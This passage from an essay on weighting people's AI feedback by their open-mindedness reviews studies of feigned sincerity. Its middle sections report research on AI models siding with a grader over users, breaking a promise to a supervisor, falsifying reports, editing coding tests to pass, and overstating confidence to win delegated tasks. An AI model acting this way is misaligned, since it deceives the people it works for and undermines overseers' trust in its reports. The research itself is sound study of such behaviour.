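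Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups. Each person wrote about a field they had experience in and one they didn't, first on their own and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pitches had involved ChatGPT. The researchers put the increase in the judges' mistakes at 4–9%, based on logarithmic measures. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance.

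ChatGPT made the pitches more alike, so evaluators were less sure which writers were experts, but it didn't make them think that more of the writers were experts. The evaluators also said they would pay 6–9% more for another source of information, such as a background check, though they didn't have to spend any money.

For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and on one measure the evaluators' judgments became more accurate. The researchers suggest that experts with limited English still know their field's vocabulary and can use it to get better results from ChatGPT.

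*Labor Market Signals*, a paper by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues that the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in 2026, reports two field experiments in which ChatGPT improved letters without clearly helping applicants. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write to one of four large companies about an entry-level job. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.22 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. But the recruiters were not clearly more likely to want to interview applicants from that group.

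The letters improved mainly in their opening and closing paragraphs. Clarity and the section on the applicant's motivation mattered most for getting an interview, and neither improved by more than chance could explain, even though most students asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation. The motivation section is probably the part of a job application most like a personal account of changing one's mind. But the result is weak evidence that AI struggles with such accounts, because a study of 137 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and the students used GPT-3.5, which was already dated in spring 2024 and writes far worse than current models.

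In the second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at telling which ones ChatGPT had helped with. When the researchers told them which ones it had helped with, the recruiters rated the best human-written letters more highly, but not the weak or average ones. A disclosure rule could therefore help good writers who don't use AI if people obeyed it, but pretenders would have no reason to obey.

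These experiments seem less alarming than the Freelancer.com studies partly because they measure different things. The Dutch recruiters judged letters from a group in which only some people had ChatGPT, and they didn't know that anyone was testing ChatGPT's effects. Their ratings show what AI does to a letter, but not how employers respond once everybody can use AI. The Freelancer.com studies show that response, but both come from a single website and neither has an independent record of workers' ability. Cowgill and colleagues knew who the experts were, but their evaluators took part in an online exercise with little at stake.

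### Concessions on request

Columbia Business School quotes Wright as saying the findings apply to almost any field where persuasion and expertise meet, "even politics". Applying them to sincerity takes more care, because a pretender may be just as clever and well informed as a sincere person.

AI makes it easy to fake displays of open-mindedness that used to take some work, such as a fair summary of an opponent's case or an explanation of which argument changed one's mind and why. Participants used to have to read and understand the argument to write one of these. Now they can paste it into a chatbot and ask for a thoughtful concession, perhaps with a moving story about a sick parent. AI makes no difference to displays that were always effortless, such as saying "You've convinced me".

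An organised group could also ask an AI for a thousand different stories, which would make its members seem to have reached the same view independently. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that varied accounts are genuine. Galdin and Silbert found that after AI arrived, proposals varied more in how tailored they were, even though the differences had become less informative.

Suppose that before AI, 45 of the 60 sincere participants and 10 of the 40 strategic ones could write a convincing account of changing their mind. If a convincing account triples a participant's weight, sincere participants have 71% of the influence. Then all 40 strategic participants use AI to produce convincing accounts. Fifty of the sincere participants also produce convincing accounts, but the other ten insist on writing their own and do it badly. The sincere participants' share of the influence falls to 57%, below the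 60% they would have under equal weights.

AI could help some sincere people too. A nurse who changed her mind after years on a ward may find it hard to explain why, and a chatbot could help her. If most of the people who used to fail were like her, AI would make the evaluator's judgments more accurate, as it seems to have done for experts with limited English. But those experts knew things about their field that the novices didn't. A pretender can make up years on a ward, or have the chatbot do it, and unless the evaluator checks the details, the invented story may sound as good as the nurse's.

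### Whether a harder test would help

An evaluator could ask for more, such as ten summaries of opposing arguments instead of one. Whether this works depends on how AI changes the burden for each type of participant. As before, a test can separate pretenders from sincere participants only if the ratio of the pretenders' burden to the sincere participants' burden is greater than the ratio of the values they place on the extra weight. Suppose each unit of difficulty is a burden of 1 for sincere participants and 3 for pretenders, and the extra weight is worth 10 to sincere participants and 20 to pretenders.

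| Effect of AI | Cost per unit, sincere | Cost per unit, pretenders | Difficulty that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | above 6.7, up to 10 |
| Cuts both costs by 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | above 67, up to 100 |
| Helps pretenders more | 0.5 | 0.6 | none |
| Makes the costs equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

If AI cuts the effort of passing a test by 90% for both sincere people and pretenders, a test ten times as hard works exactly as well as the old one. If AI makes the effort equal for both groups, no level of difficulty can separate them unless pretenders want the influence less than sincere people do.

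Written work will probably end up taking pretenders about as much effort as it takes sincere people. A fair summary may have been harder for pretenders because they had to spend time on views they disliked, but a chatbot can do that part for them. People then only have to paste in some text and check the result, which is about equally easy for everyone. Asking for ten summaries mostly adds pasting for everyone and reading for the evaluator.

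What people add to an AI draft may still show some effort. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI letters that Cui and colleagues studied within a minute of clicking the tool. When a worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter than was usual for them, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. This doesn't show that the editing helped, because workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them. Three extra minutes also wouldn't deter someone who feigns open-mindedness to gain lasting influence over an AI.

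The evaluator could instead have people write in a supervised room or talk to an interviewer. In a follow-up survey by Cowgill and colleagues, people judging job candidates preferred interviews more often than any other alternative. Either method would restore some of the effort that AI removed, but effort was a weak test even before AI, and pretenders could rehearse with a chatbot playing the interviewer.

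AI does much less to help people fake displays that involve giving something up. A chatbot can write a participant's promise to accept the result of a study, but it can't make an unfavorable result any less unwelcome. It might help a pretender predict which studies will go their way. To counter this, the evaluator could get its own AI forecasts and choose a study whose result still looks uncertain.

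## Experiments that change what the judge is believed to want

Studying a well-written concession more closely may not show whether it came from a sincere person, a pretender or a pretender's chatbot. An evaluator could instead keep the arguments the same and vary what participants think will please the evaluator. Suppose many people hear the same argument for putting a user's freedom ahead of safety, but half think the evaluator finds such arguments strong and half think the evaluator finds them weak. If far more people concede in the first group, the argument can't explain the difference, because both groups heard it.

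### People who know their audience's views

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run experiments like this since 1983, though he was studying how people think when they expect to justify their views to someone. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes one of the 1983 studies, in which people who knew their listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards the listener's but didn't think in more complex ways. People who didn't know the listener's views kept their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to criticise their own position in advance.

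*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) extended this with 325 people. Subjects wrote down their thoughts on four issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons, and rated each policy on seven-point scales. Some expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to defend their ratings in a taped conversation with another subject, and the researchers said this person was liberal, said they were conservative, or said nothing about their views. Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

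These are the averages for people who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies:

| Expected listener | Attitude (higher is more liberal) | Complexity of thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

The people expecting a liberal and the people expecting a conservative ended up 1.12 points apart on the same policies.

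Other subjects, who also knew who the listener would be, rated the policies first and hardly shifted (4.71 for a liberal listener and 4.67 for a conservative one). Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to adopt the listener's view almost automatically, but they concluded that much of the shift came from people working out how the listener saw the issue and taking in some of that perspective. So people who move towards their audience may be considering real reasons rather than pretending, though mostly reasons on the audience's side.

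Quick first answers might therefore be less affected by the audience, although a pretender could prepare one in advance. Recording them to catch people who invent a change of mind could also make sincere participants more defensive. Among people who rated the policies first, those who expected a listener with unknown views then had simpler thoughts than those who expected no listener (1.39 versus 1.64), apparently because they were preparing to defend their ratings. Collecting first answers anonymously, before participants know they will have to defend them, might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

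The 1989 experiment replicates the 1983 pattern, but Tetlock led both. He and his colleagues cite three other teams with similar results on careful thinking. Results in the field are less clear. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

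Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) literature review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, examines when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. According to Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously, but it can also make them defensive or distract them with nearly irrelevant details. They also describe a worry that intelligence analysts who are judged by how rigorously they reason, instead of by whether they are right, may put their effort into looking rigorous. An evaluator of responsiveness has to judge people's reasoning, since values have no outcome to check that reasoning against.

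Participants might be more thoughtful if evaluators keep their opinions to themselves. But evaluators shouldn't reward complex answers, because anyone can imitate complexity by adding qualifiers. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described complex political rhetoric as full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although".

### Teaching an AI model what its grader wants

Researchers can change beliefs much more directly in AI models. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

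Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by making the grader and the users disagree. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers describing, for example, a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy then uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is siding with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

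An earlier version of the test, with documents about only one party's wishes, had failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. A sincere participant might reason the same way, taking an evaluator's approval of an argument as evidence that the argument is good.

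To check the improved test, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model had already favoured the grader.

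They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed much less between versions, so later versions weren't just following every document more closely.

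The clearest result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed to break the promise to finish the job. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

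In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Anyone who saw only the honesty column would think the late version was more trustworthy, because it broke its promise less often.

Percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100, so for coding style Højmark and colleagues compared log-odds instead. Applying the same measure to the late version's promises gives

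$$\log\frac{0.87}{0.13}-\log\frac{0.09}{0.91}\approx 4.2$$

compared with about 0.7 for the early version. In other words, changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The method also worked on models that were known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

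The evidence that models side more with the grader as training goes on comes from the single o3 run, and most of the tasks in the study were short. A small shift is also hard to interpret, because the models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working. An evaluator would have the same problem if a participant forgot what the evaluator was supposed to like.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The biggest obstacle to using this test on people is that an evaluator can't train beliefs into them. The researchers avoided simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because a capable model may recognise that as a test. People would have to be told the evaluator's preferences or pick them up from hints, and they might become just as suspicious.

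### Overstating confidence to get work

Another design keeps the judge's wishes fixed and varies whether an answer earns anything. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate, and sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

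They prove that honest reports can't be an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user trusted every report, she would blame each failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. But once she suspects exaggeration, the agent can lose its next job if it fails. Suppose the agent has a 15% chance of completing a task. If it claims high confidence, it earns this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. Exaggerating is worthwhile if the agent values this round's fee at more than 85% of the next.

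The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain a misleading report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and did so more often when the present fee mattered more.

In another experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions. It gave its confidence once when asked directly and once as part of the game:

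| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row is the most worrying for an evaluator because right and wrong answers became harder to tell apart. The evaluator could have subtracted the exaggeration if it had been the same for everyone. Using the reports from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating to an honest agent. Even if the user knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss would remain.

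### Testing people in the same way

To look for feigned openness, the evaluator should vary whether participants think a change of mind will earn them anything. Some could have reason to believe that the evaluator likes people who revise their views, and others that the evaluator likes people who hold firm under pressure. The evaluator would also have to vary the quality of the arguments. In this made-up example, the figures show how often four kinds of people give way:

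| Person | Good argument, revising rewarded | Good argument, firmness rewarded | Bad argument, revising rewarded | Bad argument, firmness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Careless pretender | 80% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Clever pretender | 80% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If everyone believed that revising was rewarded, the clever pretender would look like the most responsive person. Changing what people believe is rewarded exposes the pretender, who rejects even good arguments when firmness is rewarded. The stubborn person ignores what the evaluator wants, so the evaluator must also vary the quality of the arguments to avoid mistaking stubbornness for sincerity.

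Researchers may be able to vary what participants believe the evaluator wants without lying to them. If some evaluators actually lean towards freedom and others towards safety, researchers could assign them at random and tell participants their evaluator's views. Suppose sincere people end up 4 points closer to freedom on a 100-point scale under a freedom-leaning evaluator than under a safety-leaning one, and strategic people end up 20 points closer. With 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants, the average difference is 10.4 points, the same as if everyone had shifted by 10.4. Comparing the groups therefore shows how much participants adapt to the evaluator on average, but not which of them are pretending.

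To learn about individuals, the evaluator has to vary what it seems to want from topic to topic. Suppose each participant hears arguments on ten unrelated topics, and chance determines whether the evaluator seems to favour giving way on each. If sincere people do what the evaluator seems to want on 55% of topics and pretenders do so on 90%, a rule that flags anyone who matches on at least eight topics would flag about 93% of the pretenders and 10% of the sincere people. If the evaluator then gives unflagged participants three times the weight of flagged ones, the sincere participants' share of influence rises from 60% to about 79%.

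The evaluator could also tell people that their responses on some topics will not affect their weight, choosing different topics for different people. A pretender has no reason to concede on those topics. But if the evaluator used those responses to set weights, the announcement would be false, and future participants would find out. Unrewarded topics are therefore better for checking whether the scheme encourages pretence than for scoring individuals.

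A third experiment would compare how people argue before and after they learn about the weights, much as Arghal and colleagues asked the same questions inside and outside the game. Some participants should hear about the weights later than others, because people may also change as they get used to the discussions. Suppose concessions rise from 20% to 45% among those who know about the weights and from 20% to 25% among those who haven't yet heard. The announcement then accounts for about 20 percentage points of the rise. Some of these extra concessions may be sincere, because people who expect to be judged may also listen more carefully. The comparison works only once, because later participants will already have heard about the weights.

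### Sincere people respond to the judge too

Tetlock's subjects had no influence to gain, and their only reason to please the listener was a conversation with another subject. Even so, the attitudes they expressed shifted by almost a fifth of the scale depending on the listener's politics. If the evaluator gave extra weight only to people who showed no such shift, many ordinary people would not get it.

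The evaluator could measure how much people shift when they know they can't earn any weight, and treat only a shift larger than that as suspicious. Even this might be unfair to some groups. Rudnev and colleagues found that people in Honduras reported more humility towards those of higher standing, so people used to deferring to authority could look more strategic than those used to getting their way.

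Participants may also shift to follow the evaluator out of politeness, out of respect for the evaluator's judgment, or to gain influence, and the shift alone isn't enough to tell which. To test whether respect was the motive, Højmark and colleagues gave another party the opposite preference. An evaluator could similarly tell participants that two equally expert panels disagree, but that only one of them sets the weights. Participants who treat expert opinion as evidence should give both panels about the same attention, while those who are pretending will follow the panel that can reward them.

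### How pretenders could pass

A participant can defeat the test most easily by recognising it. Someone who hears pointed remarks about how much the evaluator admires firmness may guess that they are a trap and give way to good arguments anyway. The test would be hard to keep secret once its results affected anyone's weight. A reader of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong post about the o3 study, raised a similar doubt about AI models. The reader asked whether the method works partly because developers don't yet use it in training, so models haven't learned to be suspicious of it.

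Participants who talk to one another will notice even sooner. If each person is randomly given one of two versions, a group of ten has a 99.8% chance of including people who heard different ones. Openly assigning participants to evaluators with different views avoids this problem because nothing is hidden. But an organised group could still work out what the evaluator is comparing and agree to behave the same way under every evaluator.

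A cautious pretender can pass this test without knowing about it. If they can't tell what the evaluator wants, they may give way to every good argument, whoever is judging and whether or not it counts. Their behaviour then matches a sincere person's, so no comparison of this kind will expose them. They may be willing to make real concessions on the questions they care about, because triple weight can more than make up for the loss, as in the earlier example of ten people.

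## Weighting rules that allow for pretence

A cautious pretender can pass most tests of sincerity, but only by yielding to good arguments whenever they are offered. The AI will then act on the values this person states, whatever they privately think. So it makes sense to ask how much harm pretence does before asking which weighting rule is best for dealing with it.

### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

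Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of an essay from 1995, asks why selfish people in an assembly argue when they could bargain or call a vote. He gives five reasons. One is that listeners with no stake in the matter may respond to a general principle. Another is that a speaker who seems to act on principle is harder to push into a compromise. All five depend on some people being sincerely impartial and on no one knowing for certain who they are.

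The selfish speaker then looks for an impartial argument for something close to, but not exactly, what they want, because listeners are suspicious of principles that suit the speaker too well. Rich people who propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else will persuade few others, even if they say that everyone will eventually benefit. They do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", and expects it to produce fairer decisions, on average, than open bargaining.

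The same thing could happen with weights. In the earlier example of ten people rating freedom against safety, the two pretenders at 90 raised the average to 61 when they got triple weight without changing their stated rating, but only to 53 when they had to announce 70 to get it.

But people choose their own impartial arguments, and may find one that requires them to give up very little. One of Elster's examples is Yale University in the 1920s, which wanted fewer Jewish students but didn't want an open quota after a scandal at Harvard. It adopted a geographical diversity policy, which reduced admissions from New York. The policy also kept out some New Yorkers who weren't Jewish, but the need to appear impartial had little civilizing effect.

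Elster admits that his claims are speculative. He also thinks public debate has a drawback, since people who have committed themselves in front of an audience find it hard to back down. Madison later said that secrecy had left members of the 1787 convention, which drafted the US constitution, free to change their minds. But secrecy also makes it easier for people to bargain openly for their own interests. The political scientist Naurin tested the effect of publicity on business lobbyists, using interviews with lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and a set of previously confidential letters. Publicity seemed to do less good than its supporters hope, but lobbyists adapted to the norms of public argument even in private. Participants might therefore still feel some pressure to follow those norms when an evaluator interviews them privately.

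### Coming to believe what one says

Pretence would matter even less if it eventually became sincere. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster finds this hope in theories on which public discussion improves people's preferences, so that someone who keeps praising the common good ends up caring about it. Elster sympathises, but he warns against explaining the change by people's wish to bring their thoughts into line with their words. He doubts that preferences formed this way are a person's own. They would also be a poor sign of responsiveness to reasons, since reciting a view is not a reason to hold it. Elster would rather rely on the power of reason, because someone who has to speak in terms of reasons is also exposed to them.

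Psychologists study how what people say affects their attitudes through induced compliance, in which people argue against their own view and then report what they think. In a 1983 experiment, students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote essays in favour of one. Those who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes more than those the researchers told to write. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large, and each group had only ten people.

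In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees. This time, stressing that students were free to refuse made no significant difference. But students who had argued for higher fees ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay. They were more likely to have changed their attitude to the fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

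So arguing for a view may shift people towards it a little, perhaps because they have to think of reasons for it. It is unclear how much this would help an evaluator. The students reported their attitudes straight after writing, so the change may not have lasted. They also had no influence to gain, and on the older theory a large reward prevents the change, because people can tell themselves that they only said it for the reward. That theory is now in some doubt, and Sleegers (2024) raises substantial concerns in *When Replication Fails* about the reliability of the whole method. Also, a pretender who has a chatbot write the concession doesn't have to think of the reasons.

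### Rewarding improvement as well as scores

Some people who want extra weight might earn it by actually becoming more responsive to reasons. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort that improves the trait an evaluator cares about from effort that improves only the score. For example, a teacher sees a student's scores but not the effort behind them. The student can raise both homework and test scores by studying, or raise just one of them by copying homework answers or cheating on the test.

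Whether any grading rule can make studying the best choice depends on how efficient the shortcuts are, and the same is true of open-mindedness. Suppose that an hour spent honestly working through an opponent's argument adds 2 points to a participant's score for summarising it and 2 points to their score for explaining their response. An hour of memorising summaries adds 3 points to the first score only, and an hour of rehearsing explanations adds 3 points to the second only. Faking the results of one honest hour takes 80 minutes, 40 of memorising and 40 of rehearsing, so honest work is faster. Adding the two scores together is enough to encourage it.

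If a chatbot raises both shortcuts to 5 points an hour, faking takes 24 minutes for each score, or 48 minutes in total. Any rule that gives people more credit for higher scores will now favour faking. With *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> for the points that an honest hour adds to each score, and *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> for what an hour of each shortcut adds, honest work can be the best choice only if

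$$\frac{h_1}{s_1}+\frac{h_2}{s_2}\ge 1$$

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever a rule of this kind can encourage the right effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. The evaluator therefore needs tasks that are hard to fake separately more than a clever formula. Adding a third task, such as answering unexpected questions about the argument, helps if honest work also prepares people for it and the existing shortcuts don't.

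Repeated assessment may help too. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over between rounds but gaming has to be repeated each time, which makes improvement more attractive. Someone who has learned to weigh arguments well doesn't have to learn it again, whereas a pretender has to prepare for every new argument. But pretending may also get easier with practice.

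More seriously, practice may only make people better at recognising good arguments, which would also help pretenders choose which concessions to fake.

### Trusting a score less than the data suggest

Some people exaggerate their openness more than others, so the evaluator can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every score. A high score may come from a responsive person or from someone who is very keen to score well or has been well coached.

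Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much a decision-maker should rely on such a score. Let η be the score a person would get with nothing at stake, which stands here for their real responsiveness, and let γ be how readily they game the score. The evaluator estimates responsiveness by multiplying the observed score *x* by a number β and adding a constant. The more the evaluator relies on the score, the more people game it:

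$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

The number *m* is larger when the stakes are higher or the score is easier to manipulate. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the constant removes the average exaggeration. The average squared error in the evaluator's estimates is then

$$(1-\beta)^2 + m^2\beta^4$$

The first term is the error from understating real differences between people, and it disappears when β is 1. The second term is the error from gaming. It grows quickly with β because a higher β makes people game more and also makes the evaluator give the result more weight.

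With *m* at 1, the results are:

| How the evaluator chooses β | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimise the error, allowing for people's reaction | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keep adjusting to the latest data until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Use the relationship found before anyone was gaming | 1 | 1.00 |

If an evaluator calibrates the score on people with nothing to gain and then uses it unchanged to hand out influence, the evaluator would do no better than by ignoring the score. The psychological tests could have this problem, because their developers calibrated them on people who had nothing to gain.

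The best value, 0.59, is hard to stick to because, once people have responded to it, 0.74 would give more accurate estimates of that particular group. If participants expect the evaluator to raise the value afterwards, they will game the score more from the start, and the process ends up at 0.68. The evaluator therefore has to commit to the rule in advance and leave some useful information unused. The benefit of committing looks small in this example, but it is very large for some other parameter values in the model.

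Higher stakes make the score less useful. If *m* is 3 instead of 1, the best β falls to one third and the error rises to 0.56. Taking the score at face value would give an error of 9, far worse than ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik show that when real responsiveness and readiness to game are unrelated or rise together, the best β keeps falling towards zero as stakes or manipulability increase, and the stakes are very high when the score earns influence over a widely used AI.

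In practice, the least responsive people may well game the most. With *m* at 1 and a correlation of −0.5 between η and γ, the best β is 0.56 and the error is 0.43. But if people game only a little, the same correlation can justify a β above 1, because the unresponsive people raise their scores slightly towards everyone else's and the evaluator has to stretch the remaining differences.

An evaluator could try to estimate the amount of gaming by comparing scores before and after announcing the weights. Suppose the variance of the scores is 1 before the announcement and 1.25 after it, with β at 0.5. If responsiveness and gaming are unrelated, then *m* is 1 in the units used above. But scores may also spread out because some people start thinking harder, and the model treats that effort as gaming.

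*Muddled Information* (2019), a companion paper by Frankel and Kartik, shows that stronger incentives make people's behaviour reveal more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would naturally do. It also shows that letting more observers see the behaviour can make it less informative for the existing ones. For example, if employers or other AI companies started using an evaluator's openness scores, people would have more reason to game them, and the original evaluator would learn less.

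### Setting a pass mark

Many rules use a pass mark instead of a sliding scale. Computer scientists call the problem of people gaming such rules strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. In their model, the designer publishes a rule for sorting people into two groups, and people then change their measured characteristics if the reward is worth it. The designer anticipates this when choosing the rule.

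Suppose that with nothing at stake, sincere participants would score at least 7 out of 10 for openness and pretenders would score less. Everyone is willing to put in enough effort to gain up to 2 points. A pass mark of 7 lets in any pretender who would naturally score 5 or more. A pass mark of 9 keeps out all the pretenders and still lets in the sincere participants, but those who would naturally score 7 have to exaggerate by 2 points and would fail if they refused.

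If pretenders are willing to raise their scores by 5 points and sincere people by only 2, no pass mark can separate the groups completely, and costly signals fail under the same condition.

A pass mark also creates a strong temptation for people just below it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which is harder but reliable, or manipulate their score, which is easier but may not work. People close to the pass mark choose manipulation because they need only a little luck to pass, so improving isn't worth the extra effort. Moving the pass mark changes who is in this position, but not the overall pattern. A sliding scale avoids the sudden jump at the pass mark, but it gives almost everyone a small reason to exaggerate.

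According to Frankel and Kartik, Braverman and Garg (2019) argue for adding randomness to such decisions, which can make them more accurate and reduce the effort people waste on manipulation. An evaluator might give extra weight to participants with middling scores at random, with a probability that rises with the score, so that one faked point would never determine whether someone receives it.

### Misreporting the values themselves

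People can also lie about their values, even if openness earns them nothing. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings of three or more options. If every option can win, no single person always decides, and the rule doesn't use chance, then someone will sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies this to people who rate an AI's answers. One person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If all three rate honestly, the average is 5. By giving it 0 instead, the first person can lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 they think is right.

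The median avoids this problem. It is 6 whether the first person says 3 or 0, and nobody can bring it closer to their own view by lying. This is consistent with the theorem because ratings on a single scale are a special case, in which each person has a favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it.

But the median doesn't remove the motive to feign openness. If eight people rate freedom at 40 and two at 90, the median is 40. If the two at 90 get triple weight, they have 6 units against 8, and the median stays at 40. If they get five times the normal weight, they have 10 units against 8, and the median jumps to 90. A weighted median is therefore safer than a weighted average against small groups of pretenders, but much worse once they control more than half of the weight. Honest minorities also have just as little influence on it as small groups of pretenders do.

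In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the form a rule must take if nobody can ever gain by lying. In effect, the other participants' reports alone determine each participant's menu of possible AI behaviours, and the rule picks that participant's favourite from it.

A rule that gives people weight for displaying openness breaks this condition, because people can enlarge their own menus. In the example of ten people, one of the two at 90 can set the average anywhere from 41 to 51 by reporting a number between 0 and 100. If a feigned concession triples that person's weight, the range becomes 34 to 59. The menus stay fixed only if each person's weight depends on something that person can't influence.

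Wojtowicz and colleagues identify some rules that satisfy the condition, assuming that people's preferences have a fairly simple mathematical form. One is to vote separately on each choice the AI might face. Another, called random dictatorship, is to draw one participant by lot and follow that person's values. Under this rule, everyone does best by reporting honestly, because a report matters only if the person who made it wins the draw. The team also shows that a single AI model can reproduce the expected result of the lottery, so no one person would actually have to be given control of the AI. But if showing openness improved people's chances in the draw, they would again have a reason to fake it.

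Work on the messier data that AI companies collect is more tentative. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose method leaves people who compare pairs of AI answers with almost nothing to gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews attempts to train neural networks to learn good rules from data. Some learned rules seem to make honesty the best policy during training, but a harder search then finds lies that benefit the liar. An evaluator who tested a weighting rule against simulated pretenders would face the same risk, because real pretenders might be cleverer.

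### Comparing the alternatives

Giving everyone the same weight removes the motive to feign openness, and nobody has to judge anyone's character. Taking the median of these equally weighted views would also remove most of the motive to exaggerate.

The drawback of equal weights is that a person who ignores every argument counts as much as one who listens. Equal weights also do nothing to encourage people to listen, an objection Kleinberg and Raghavan make to rules that ignore behaviour in general. They still need protection against people who take part several times under different names. Conitzer and colleagues note that this danger is serious online but absent when coworkers vote by raising their hands in a room. They leave open whether equal votes are right for AI feedback.

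**A cap on extra weight.** The evaluator could reward openness, but only slightly. The table shows the share of influence that sincere participants would have in the earlier example, with 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants.

| Weight for displaying openness | Only the sincere display it | 40 of the sincere and all of the strategic display it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 60% | 60% |
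| 1.2 | 64% | 59% |
| 3 | 82% | 54% |
| 10 | 94% | 51% |

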